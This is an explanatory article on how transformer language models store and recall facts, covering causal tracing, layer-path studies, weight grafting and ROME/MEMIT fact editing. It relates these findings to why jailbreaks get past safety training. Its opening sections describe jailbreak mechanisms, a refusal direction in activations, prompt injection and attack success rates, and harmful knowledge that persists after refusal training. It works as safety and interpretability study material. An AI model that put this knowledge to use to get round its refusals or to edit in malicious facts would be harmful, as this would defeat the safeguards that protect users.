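# How large language models store and recall knowledge, and what this explains about their security failures

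## Background: stored knowledge, safety training and jailbreaks

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer. Training on enormous amounts of text stores facts, phrases and sometimes whole passages in the model. Developers then train it further to decline requests for harmful material. Attackers keep finding ways around this safety training, and researchers have asked whether the way models store and recall knowledge explains why. The answer depends on how a transformer works, what it means for a model to "know" something, and what safety training does to that knowledge.

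### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Suppose the text is "Oasis played their first gig at the", and the correct next word is "Boardwalk", the name of a club. The vectors for these tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts.

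Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is, then adds a blend of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance, to the current token's vector. Information about "Oasis" and "gig" can therefore reach the final "the", where the model makes its prediction.

The feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector h by one matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each of these through a simple nonlinear function σ, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length:

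$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The entries of the long middle list are what researchers usually mean by the neurons of a language model.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that every position carries a running sum, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the sum after layer ℓ in a form that comes down to this, if one leaves out some rescaling steps:

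$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{FF}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer so far. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the sum at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

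The additive form makes it easy for a researcher to delete one term, or swap it for the same term from a run on another text, and see how the prediction changes. Based on such experiments, Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information, and feed-forward layers as often transforming it and retrieving facts.

The entries of the matrices are called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, which are then the same for every text. The vectors are called activations, and the model computes them anew for each text. Anything the model learned in training must therefore be stored in the weights, while its interpretation of a particular request is in the activations.

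### Storage and recall

Here, storage means that a model's weights contain information from which the model could produce a fact. Recall is the computation that produces the fact on a given prompt. A wrong answer alone does not show whether storage or recall failed, because a model that never learned where Oasis first played may give the same wrong reply as one that learned it but cannot retrieve it.

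Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a test that separates them even for commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, which they call encoding, they gave a model the original article text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question put in that place. To test knowledge they took the surrounding text away and asked four questions, two in the original direction (where did Oasis play first?) and two reversed (which band played its first gig there?), with different wordings. Each model answered every question eight times. If g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that were correct, the two definitions are:

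- the model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two storage tasks;
- the model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (generating intermediate reasoning before the answer). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall without it. Models encoded rare facts within a few percentage points as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25%. Models found reversed questions harder than direct ones, although they did equally well on both when the questions were multiple-choice.

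Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. The multiple-choice result is less affected by this problem, because it compares direct and reversed questions in the same format. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they assemble training data. Near-complete storage of these facts does not guarantee near-complete storage of scarcer material, which may well include hazardous technical knowledge.

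Similarly, *Inside-Out* (2025) finds that models consistently hold more factual knowledge in their internal states than they express in their outputs. In the extreme case, a model knew an answer perfectly but was very unlikely to generate it even once over many attempts. For safety, this means that a model's repeated failure to produce information is weak evidence that it lacks that information.

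Knowing a fact also differs from having memorised a passage. A model may answer every question about Oasis's first gig but be unable to reproduce any article on the band, and it may recite a paragraph but fail simple questions about its content. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the definitions of memorisation in use. Verbatim memorisation is exact reproduction of training text. In the usual test, the model is given the beginning of a training passage, and the passage is "discoverably" memorised if the model produces the rest exactly. "Extractable" memorisation is harder for an attacker to demonstrate, because they must find a prompt that produces the passage without having access to the training data. Approximate memorisation allows small differences, up to a chosen threshold. The storage test of Calderon and colleagues resembles the test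 for discoverable memorisation, but the model has to supply only one missing name or date, so passing it does not show that the model has memorised the article.

### Pretraining and safety training

The model acquires most of this knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This process rewards accurate prediction on any subject, including how to make a poison. Developers can remove some harmful material from the data beforehand. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, this can reduce complex risks such as advice linked to weapons, but the datasets are too large to clean of ordinary offensive text.

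Safety training comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and developers adjust the weights towards the answers people prefer, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal. Another AI model can make some of these judgements instead. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used alternative, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate scoring step. All these methods reward and penalise outputs. A model can satisfy them either by losing the harmful knowledge or by keeping it and learning when to decline, and the training objective does not favour losing it.

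Some training methods already treat refusal and the removal of harmful knowledge as separate goals. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* argues that the loss function of direct preference optimisation is poorly suited to teaching refusal, and replaces it with two components. The first trains the model to refuse even after it has begun an unsafe answer. The second is targeted unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the harmful knowledge. Unlearning would be largely unnecessary if ordinary refusal training already erased that knowledge.

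### Jailbreaks and the 2023 account

A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Most jailbreaks are reworded or disguised requests, but the term also covers tampering with the activations or weights of a model that the attacker controls. Prompt injection is a different attack, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as combining untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. For example, a web page may contain hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises it. These instructions need not ask for anything the model would refuse or draw on dangerous knowledge.

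The best-known explanation of jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, occurs because a model learns to be capable and helpful as well as safe, and some requests make these aims conflict. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request presented as an innocent educational question. The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore be able to process a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

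Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used these two failure modes to design attacks, which they tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models. The attacks succeeded on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests drawn from the developers' own adversarial testing, and did better than existing improvised attacks. The researchers concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the models' capabilities. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate. The experiment therefore shows that the models failed to refuse, but not how much correct harmful information they had.

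The second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes continued progress in training models to resist attacks, with falling success rates for prompt injection. It also describes a shift to "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring, so a model's refusal is now often one barrier among several. Even so, Help Net Security puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts.

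The 2023 account has predictive value, because new attacks derived from it worked. But it concerns only inputs and outputs. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called it a prominent hypothesis and considered the reasons for the failures insufficiently understood. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may carry out very different computations. "Competing objectives" fits both a model that detects the harm and answers anyway, and a model that fails to detect the harm because of the helpful framing. Telling these apart requires examining the model's internal computations.

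### Four candidate explanations

Studies of model internals bear on four more specific explanations.

One explanation for jailbreaks is that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the weights, and a jailbreak gives access to it. Indirect support comes from work on code-writing models, cited by Xiong and colleagues, in which data memorised during fine-tuning mostly survived later reinforcement learning from human feedback. If this explanation holds for harmful knowledge, a model whose refusal is switched off should answer harmful questions accurately as well as willingly, without being given new information.

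A language model computes a refusal signal separately from its stored knowledge, and a jailbreak weakens that signal. Researchers have found a direction in the model's activations that behaves like this signal, so restoring it during a successful attack should bring the refusal back.

**Unrecognised harm** is the explanation that an attack disguises a request so that the model's activations never mark it as harmful. This is the internal counterpart of at least one version of mismatched generalisation. It cannot explain attacks in which the model still represents the request as harmful but complies anyway.

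**Superposition.** According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more features (roughly, concepts it can detect and use) than a layer has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. An attacker might exploit this interference to disrupt refusal through features that seem unrelated to it. Of the proposed explanations, this one has the least established premise. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when features do not outnumber neurons.

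More than one of these can be true. Persistent knowledge is compatible with each of the other three, and different types of attack may work in different ways.

### What a good explanation must do

An explanation should survive intervention. It is fairly easy to show that information about harm can be read from a model's activations, and much harder to show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues set out measures for the second task. Necessity is the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers disable the component in question:

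$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component disabled}}{\text{normal performance}}$$

If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, but only 9 after researchers disable a component, the component's necessity for refusal is 0.9, because refusals fall by 90%. Sufficiency is the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers disable everything else. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on others, since damage that makes a model refuse less may also make it write worse. Researchers need to compare all three measures with results for randomly chosen components of the same size. High scores on all three are rare, and by the survey's estimate, the mechanisms researchers identify typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Even a well-confirmed mechanism may not give reliable control, because other parts of the network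 can compensate.

An explanation of why jailbreaks work should also predict which new requests will get through and which will not. Researchers who look only at a handful of successful jailbreaks can always find something in the activations that accompanied them. The explanation is more credible if its predictions are correct, and if it holds when somebody rewords the prompts or repeats the analysis with different random settings.

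Stored knowledge is a precondition of many harmful answers, but it cannot explain why a reworded request succeeds after the original was refused. A model cannot give accurate instructions for making a toxin unless it has the information, from its weights or from the prompt. When an attacker only rewords a request, however, the weights are the same in both runs, so the model has the same stored knowledge when it refuses as when it complies. The difference must arise in the activations, which the same weights compute from two different texts.

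## Tracing how a fact is recalled in a running model

Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a language model such as Llama continues with "German". To find out how, researchers record the model's activations, change some of them and check whether it still answers "German". Most of this work uses harmless facts, which usually have one right answer, so failures are easy to measure.

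Studies of recall split a fact into a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German). The two positions that matter most in the prompt are the last token of the subject's name, "Merkel", and the last token of the whole prompt, "is", where the model makes its prediction. The vector at "is" starts with no information about Merkel or languages, and by the final layer it must give "German" a higher score than every other word in the vocabulary.

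### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, which makes them an obvious place to look for facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work rather like a lookup table. Each neuron has a key kᵢ, which is its row in the first weight matrix, and a value vᵢ, which is its column in the second. Without the bias terms, the output of the layer is:

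$$\mathrm{FF}(h)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot h)$$

The product kᵢ·h measures how well the incoming vector h matches the key kᵢ. The function σ sets poor matches to zero, and the layer adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matches. Suppose one key matches vectors for German politicians, and its value raises the score of the word "German". At "Merkel", the coefficient mᵢ is large and the layer adds a lot of this value to the running sum, while at the name of a Brazilian footballer it adds none.

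To see what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. In the lower layers, the passages often shared only their last word. From layer 10 upwards, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

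The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into scores for the vocabulary and checked whether the top-scoring word matched the word that came after the passage with the strongest activation for its key. In the lower layers, the two words almost never matched. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004% but still a small share of the values.

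A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top predicted word differed from that of every individual memory in it. If larger models behave similarly, a fact such as Merkel's mother tongue is probably not stored in a single neuron.

Researchers still use the key-value formula, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but they read it in two ways. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting and editing facts, distinguishes the neuron-by-neuron reading above from one in which the whole list of coefficients is a single key, which the second matrix maps to a single value. On this second reading, a fact is inherently spread over many neurons. The experiment with the students does not establish either reading,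 because it recorded when memories were active but did not switch any off to see whether an answer changed.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a test that does intervene. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace activations in one run of the model with those from another. Applied to the Merkel prompt, it takes three runs:

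1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of "Angela Merkel", so that the model largely loses track of whom the prompt is about. The probability of "German" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one position and one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

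The probabilities P of the correct answer in these runs give two measures:

$$\text{total effect}=P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If the probability of "German" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after one vector is restored, the total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect of that vector is 0.35, so restoring it recovers half of the lost probability.

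Meng and colleagues repeated this for every position and layer on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring vectors in late layers at the end of the prompt also helped, unsurprisingly, because they already contain most of the answer. The researchers had not expected such a strong effect in the middle of the network, at the subject's name and well before the prediction.

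They then restored only the feed-forward output or only the attention output. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. In another test, they restored a clean vector but kept the feed-forward outputs of later layers at that position corrupted. Restoring clean vectors in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, so their earlier benefit must have depended on the feed-forward layers above them. Keeping the later attention outputs corrupted instead did not cause this drop.

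Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and output properties associated with it. These outputs accumulate at the last subject token, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact.

The peak at layer 15 shows that enough information about the subject is present by that point, but not that layer 15 supplied it, because the clean vector restored there contains whatever all the earlier layers have added. The test with frozen feed-forward outputs also points to a range of layers.

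### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Causal tracing shows where useful information is present, but not how the model selects "German" from everything it associates with Merkel. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-step account of this, based on about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

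First, the model enriches the subject by adding related information to the vector at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into vocabulary scores and looked at the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then computed what share of the 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers the share came close to 50%, whereas the average of the subject's initial token vectors gave 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Setting the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive early layers to zero reduced the share in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

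Second, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues tested this by preventing the final position from attending to selected earlier positions over a window of several layers. Blocking the words that express the relation reduced the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject had its effect in later layers, where it reduced the probability by up to 60%. So the final position receives "mother tongue" first and the information about Merkel afterwards.

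The third step is extracting the attribute. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and have their own weights. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, the combined output of the heads at the final position favoured the correct answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward part. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th among all tokens, so the heads were not merely copying a word that already dominated that vector. In 30.2% of these extractions (39.3% in GPT-J), at least one head's own weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. Attention therefore seems to store some facts as well as move information, so the simple picture of feed-forward layers as the memory is incomplete.

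Geva and colleagues saw no extraction by attention for almost a third of the facts. Their account also relies on converting intermediate vectors into words with a matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer. They acknowledge that this is a rough approximation, especially in early layers.

When the relation follows the subject, as in "Beats Music is owned by", one of the study's examples, the vector at the subject cannot depend on the relation. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", however, the relation comes first, so attention can carry it to "Merkel", and enrichment might add mostly language-related information from the start.

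For many relations, the extraction step may be mathematically simple. Hernandez and colleagues showed in 2023 that an approximately linear transformation of the subject's vector often yields the attribute, according to Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. One can write it as

$$a\approx W_r\,h_s+b_r$$

where hₛ is the vector at the subject and the matrix W_r and offset b_r depend only on the relation. A single W_r for "mother tongue" would turn the vector for Merkel into one for "German", and the vector for Bill Gates into one for "English".

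Other researchers describe recall as a circuit, a part of the network's graph of computations that carries out a particular task. A "knowledge circuit" for Merkel's mother tongue would contain the heads and feed-forward layers involved in the three steps, and the connections between them. Earlier work cited by Hochman and colleagues found "backup" heads that become active only when researchers disable the heads that normally do the job. A component may therefore have been in use even if the model gives the same answer without it.

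### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues studied the enrichment step more closely to find which layers have to process the subject's name before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts with a one-token answer that the model got right. Their method has two interventions.

With **locking**, the researchers find the layer after which the name needs no further processing. They copy the vectors for "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all the layers above it, so that those layers can't change them, while the model processes the rest of the prompt as usual. They repeat this from the lowest layer upward until they reach the first layer at which the model answers "German".

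**Isolation** tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Only a chosen set of layers processes Merkel's vectors, each receiving the output of the previous one in the set. The layers in between receive Gates's vectors. If the model still outputs "German", the layers in between were not necessary for processing Merkel's name. If it outputs "English", at least one of them mattered. Using Gates's vectors is stricter than skipping the layers, because anything that reaches later positions from them supports the wrong answer.

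The search starts from the initial vectors, takes the largest jump that preserves the answer, then does the same from the layer it reaches. In the paper's illustration, locking succeeds at layer 9. Jumping from the initial vectors to layer 5 gives the wrong language, but jumping to layer 4 works, and from there the search can jump to layer 8. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. To look for alternatives, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end at the layer found by locking.

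| Result of Hochman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer after which the name needs no further processing | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the path, counting the initial vectors as one step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts for which the search found a different path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
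| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

On average, the fact is available at the subject's name within the first quarter of the network, though some facts take until layer 15 or even 20. The vector at "is" must still pass through the remaining layers before the model can answer.

Most facts needed several layers, which is evidence against a single layer containing the fact. The skipping is less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Two-thirds of the paths in Llama skipped nothing, and the average skip was 0.7 layers, so a typical path used nearly every layer up to its end. The average in Qwen was 2.0 layers.

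Even the vector at the end of a path was often not enough to produce the right answer. When Hochman and colleagues gave that vector to all the later layers but let the earlier ones process Gates's name, the model failed for 44.5% of the facts in Llama and 56.05% in Qwen. Conflicting information about Gates cannot be the only reason. When they gave Merkel's finished vector to every layer, which left no trace of Gates, the model still failed for 37.0% of the facts in Llama and 62.65% in Qwen, although this test gives early layers a vector they would never normally receive. More likely, other positions also read from "Merkel" before its vector is complete. In a separate test, half of the Llama paths and 63.8% of the Qwen paths had at least one layer whose functions included passing information to later positions. This does not fully match a sequence in which the model first finishes enriching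 the subject and then extracts one attribute.

The model also did not always seem to work out who the subject was before retrieving facts about them. Hochman and colleagues copied vectors from each path into another prompt designed to make the model spell out the subject's name. This recovered the full name in only 12.9% of the Llama paths and 9.1% of the Qwen paths. The method may have missed identities that were present, but the model apparently can retrieve a fact without representing the subject's identity in a form this method can detect.

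The alternative paths are longer and deeper than the first ones, and their layers are partly interchangeable. For about a third of the facts in each model, the researchers could join the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer. The depth of the alternative paths depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own vector instead of Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, but their length barely changed.

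The search is greedy, meaning it takes the largest possible jump each time without reconsidering earlier choices, so it can miss other combinations of layers. Hochman and colleagues therefore treat their count of alternative paths as a lower bound. They also state a more serious limitation, which is that they found these paths by forcing the model to use them. It is unknown whether an undisturbed model ever uses them, and they may be useless remnants of training. These results are not enough to show that redundant paths make jailbreaks unavoidable, since none of the 2,000 prompts gave the model anything to refuse.

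The paper concludes that models store facts across several layers, and calls the usual view, in which facts sit in specific feed-forward layers, "simplistic and misleading". The evidence is good for distributed computation but weaker for distributed storage, because by the paper's own definition a layer may be necessary without storing the fact. It may instead retrieve part of the fact, prepare the subject's vector so that a later layer can retrieve it, or convert a retrieved fact into a form the model can use. The experiments do not separate these roles. They also treat each layer as a unit, so they do not show whether its attention or its feed-forward part was responsible. Meng and colleagues had already supposed that several middle layers contribute to a fact, so the result conflicts more with a popular simplification of their account than with the account itself.

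### Replacing weights instead of activations

Patching is limited as a way to find stored knowledge because replacing a vector also erases everything that earlier layers added to it. If the answer disappears, the researcher cannot tell whether the disturbed layer was retrieving the fact or only passing it on. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by swapping weights instead of activations.

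They begin with a base model and a copy that they have fine-tuned on new facts. As the combined model processes a prompt, it uses the fine-tuned weights for some components at some positions and the base weights everywhere else:

$$\tilde\theta_c(t)=\begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{base}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=0\\[2pt] \theta_c^{\text{tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=1\end{cases}$$

Here c is a component, such as the feed-forward part of layer 12, t is the position of the token, and γ is a switch that the researchers set. Only the fine-tuned weights can contain the new facts. If the combined model answers correctly, using those weights in the selected places was enough to recall the fact.

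Nief and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on new facts about films. For the main dataset, they invented 1,000 films, assigned real actors to them, and used templates to write about 10,000 short texts. Each test sentence named one actor, and the model had to supply the co-star. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

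Using the fine-tuned weights at only two places, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. The model can therefore add the new fact to the actor's vector as it processes the name, as in the enrichment step, or retrieve the fact at the last token, from a name processed with the base weights, which contain no information about the film. This second route was much stronger in Llama 3 and Gemma than in the two older models.

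Grafting at a position shows where the model uses the new knowledge, but not which weights contain it, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. To narrow this down, Nief and colleagues trained a second model on the same kind of sentence but without the facts under test. Language models have trouble with reversed facts, so the researchers trained this model on each pair of actors in one order only. It learned the task but could not answer the reversed question. At the last token, they then replaced selected weights in this model with those from a model trained on both orders. In Llama 3 and Gemma, the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers, together with the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads, restored most of the performance.

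Late feed-forward layers matter more here than in the three-step account, where attention does most of the extraction. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to their method, which leaves earlier computations intact. The kind of fact may matter too. A model that has just been trained on ten template texts about a film may store the cast differently from Merkel's native language, which appeared in many contexts during pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on twenty real Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rephrasings of each, the two places together still recovered nearly the full performance, but each was weaker alone.

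### How the result depends on the test

If causal tracing located where a fact is stored, different versions of the test should agree. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared several versions on 17 models, using 100 facts that the model answered correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring clean activations pointed to early feed-forward layers, as in the earlier studies. In the Qwen models, it also pointed to early attention. DeepSeek models built on Qwen resembled Qwen, and the one built on Llama resembled Llama, so the pattern seems to come from the base model.

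The other tests gave conflicting results for Qwen. Choe and colleagues first restored clean activations but kept the most influential attention layer corrupted. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced the effect of the restoration by only 8.25%, while keeping the corresponding feed-forward layer corrupted reduced it by 83.55%. When they instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, early attention again appeared important. They trust this second test more because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. They conclude that Qwen stores many facts in its early attention layers.

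Another reading is possible because "Angela Merkel" takes up more than one token, and early attention has to combine the parts of the name at the last token. Disabling that attention could leave the model with the wrong person, or none, even if the feed-forward layers store every fact about Merkel. Choe and colleagues consider that the way a model splits names into tokens may explain the difference, but say its cause remains unclear.

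Rewording the prompt can also move the result. Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with three sentences that all led to "Paris". The peak was at layer 16 for one, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for the third. For the Space Needle in Seattle, it moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These few examples come from the demonstration of a software tool, and they do not contradict the average over 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues reported. But the stored fact cannot have moved between the three Eiffel Tower sentences, so the computation that led to the answer must have changed.

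If restoring the vector at "Merkel" by patching brings back "German", the computation at that point matters for this prompt and this kind of corruption. The result does not identify a single place in the weights where the fact is stored, and the layer that tracing picks out is often not the best one to edit.

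## Editing facts in the weights, and what a successful edit proves

If a model's answer depends on certain weights, changing those weights should change the answer. Model editing tries to do this for one fact at a time without changing the model's other behaviour. Researchers developed it to correct outdated facts with less computation than retraining, but they have also treated successful edits as evidence of where a model stores its facts. Editing has worked better for correcting facts than for showing where they are stored.

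### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) together with causal tracing. ROME changes only the second matrix, W, of one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. It treats the whole list of neuron activations at a token as a key k, and the layer's output Wk as the value stored under that key. For example, an edit might aim to make the model answer "French" when asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue.

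1. **Choose a key.** The model processes several texts that end in "Angela Merkel", each with a different random beginning. The average of the neuron activations at the last token of the name is the key k\*.
2. **Find a value.** The editor replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model answers "French". A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model continues "Angela Merkel is a", so that she remains a politician. The result is the value v\*. No weights have changed yet.
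3. **Change the matrix.** The editor adds a matrix Δ to W so that the key k\* now produces v\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The third step has an exact solution. Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the gap between the new value and the old one, so the edit must satisfy Δk\* = r. For any other key k, the edit shifts the output by Δk. The average squared shift over ordinary text is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta k\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top}),\qquad C=\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$$

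where C records which directions ordinary keys use most. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Minimising this quantity under the constraint, with a vector of Lagrange multipliers λ, gives ΔC = λk\*ᵀ, and therefore Δ = λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Putting this into Δk\* = r fixes λ, and the result is:

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Δ has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of r. Such a change leaves a recognisable trace, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer. The trace may also help to expose malicious edits.

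Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the calculation. Let the first number in a value favour "German" and the second "French", and take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k^*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad v^*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, Merkel's key produces Wk\* = (3, 1), which favours "German". The gap r is (−2, 2), C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and the denominator is 1.25. Hence

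$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4&-1.6\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}1.6&-0.6\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and the new matrix maps (1, 1) to (1, 3), as required. Now take another German politician whose key is (1, 0). The output for this person moves from (2, 0) to (1.6, 0.4), so "German" still wins easily. If the editor had ignored C and treated all directions alike, the output would have been (1, 1), a tie between the two languages. Using C reduces the average squared shift from 10 to 6.4, because it puts most of the change in the direction that ordinary keys use less. The cost falls on keys that do use this direction. The output for the key (0, 1) moves from (1, 1) to (−0.6, 2.6).

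The formula also has a weakness, because the edit can affect prompts about other facts. In "Angela Merkel's profession is", the name comes before the relation, so the key at "Merkel" is much the same as in a question about her mother tongue. The edited layer will add the value that favours "French" here too.

### Many edits at once, and protection for other facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, minimises the total squared error over old and new associations together:

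$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, those of R are the gaps between the desired and current values, and C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, except that ROME requires the new value exactly and MEMIT allows an approximation. If C₀ equals C in the example above, Merkel's key produces about (1.9, 2.1) instead of (1, 3), so "French" ranks first by only a small margin.

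MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because causal tracing had pointed to a range of layers and because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. In GPT-J, it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that would make the model answer "French" if it were at the position of "Merkel" after layer 8. Layer 3 supplies one sixth of the difference between this vector and the current one. Because this change affects all later layers, the algorithm runs the model again before layer 4 supplies one fifth of the remaining difference. This continues until layer 8 supplies whatever is left, so each layer contributes about the same amount.

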